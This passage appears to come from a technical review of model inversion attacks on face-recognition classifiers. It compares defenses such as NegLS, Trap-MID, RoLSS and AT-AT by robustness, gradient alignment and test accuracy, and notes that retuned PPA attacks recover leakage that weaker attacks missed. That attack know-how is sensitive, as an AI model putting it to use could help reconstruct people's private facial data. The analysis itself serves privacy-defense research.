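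The reverse claim, that robust models leak, has better support. A classifier that withstands small perturbations has to use features that survive them, and these tend to be visible. Results from the adversarially trained FaceScrub models are consistent with this, since the robust evaluator recognized more than 90% of their reconstructions. Torp and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Felipe Mejia and colleagues, in which adversarial training made low-resolution inversion possible where it had failed before.

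NegLS also supports the claim. At a perturbation size of 0.0005, the FaceScrub ResNet-152 is still 78.4% accurate, so the theory predicts substantial leakage. Standard PPA missed most of this leakage but the retuned attack did not, so in this case the apparent exception came from a weak attack.

Robustness scores can also be wrong for the same reason, as the NegLS designers' own test had suggested. At the standard perturbation size of 0.031, Torp and colleagues' NegLS model kept 78.2% accuracy against one of AutoAttack's four attacks and at most 0.4% against the other three. Anyone using robustness to predict leakage therefore needs to measure it with several attacks.

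### Gradients that the generator can follow

Robust models might leak because the attacker's generator can follow more of their gradient. Peng and colleagues' alignment score measures how much of the target model's gradient the generator can follow, and squaring it gives the usable share of the gradient's squared length. With standard PPA on FaceScrub, Smith and colleagues measured scores of 0.14 for the undefended ResNet-152 and 0.42 for the weaker adversarially trained one, so the usable shares are about 2% and 18%.

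When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier for better alignment, leakage first rose slightly and then fell. They could not measure alignment with the attacker's generator during training, so they used the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to estimate the directions in which natural images vary. They then subtracted a reward from the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}} - \beta\,\frac{\lVert P_x \sum_i \nabla_x f_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_i \nabla_x f_i \rVert}$$

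Here $f_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, and $P_x$ keeps only the part of a gradient that lies along the estimated directions. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is a weighted sum of the same $\nabla_x f_i$, so aligning these should align the attacker's gradient too.

Alignment stayed roughly constant across ordinary models of different test accuracy, so it seems to measure something that accuracy does not. The experiment used only 100 people and small images.

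Smith and colleagues connect this with robustness. Earlier research found that the gradients of robust classifiers tend to follow visible image structure. If the attacker's generator can draw that structure, the attacker can use more of a robust model's gradient.

This mechanism is plausible, but alignment predicts leakage poorly. A regression of standard PPA's attack accuracy on the alignment score alone had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.244 on the 16 fitted models and 0.085 on the 32 others. On FaceScrub, for example, NegLS had a much higher alignment score than Trap-MID but leaked far less under standard PPA.

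Part of the problem is that the score depends on the attack used to measure it. Smith and colleagues also computed it for only 15 people per model, because each measurement takes a lot of computation. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on the inversion attack, which may be why it predicts better.

Trap-MID is a difficult case for both explanations. Trap-MID, TL-DMI and AT-AT have the three lowest alignment scores among the FaceScrub ResNet-152 models, and all three have zero robust accuracy at 0.0005. Both measures therefore group Trap-MID with AT-AT, although Trap-MID leaks 15 times as much after retuning.

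### Low leakage from models that barely work

A low attack accuracy can also mean that the classifier has not learned its task well. Torp and colleagues' CelebA results with standard PPA include several such cases:

| Target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ResNet-152 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| RoLSS, ResNet-152 | 53.7% | 4.6% |
| Weakened skip connections, ResNet-152 | 42.8% | 3.9% |
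| TL-DMI with six frozen layers, ResNet-152 | 68.8% | 8.0% |
| TL-DMI with five frozen layers, ResNet-152 | 81.4% | 28.1% |
| AT-AT, ResNet-152 | 81.9% | 4.9% |
| Undefended, ResNet-18 | 85.9% | 63.4% |
| RoLSS, ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 50.6% |

RoLSS appears to protect the ResNet-152 as well as AT-AT does, but the classifier misclassifies almost half of its test photographs. On the ResNet-18, where RoLSS lowers test accuracy by only three points, PPA still succeeds half the time. Retuning raised attack accuracy against the RoLSS ResNet-152 only to 7.2%, so RoLSS would seem to be one of the defenses that survived if test accuracy were ignored.

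TL-DMI shows a similar effect on a single architecture. Freezing one fewer layer restored almost 13 points of test accuracy and more than tripled the leakage.

An undefended model with the same test accuracy as the defended one would be a fairer baseline than a fully trained model. In the pixel-deletion experiment, stopping training early lowered test accuracy by four points and leakage by 25, but Ho and colleagues found no such drop in their own early-stopping test, so the effect of lost accuracy has to be measured separately in each setup. Lost accuracy can explain little of AT-AT's protection, because on CelebA the model is only two points less accurate than the undefended one but leaks a tenth as much under standard PPA.
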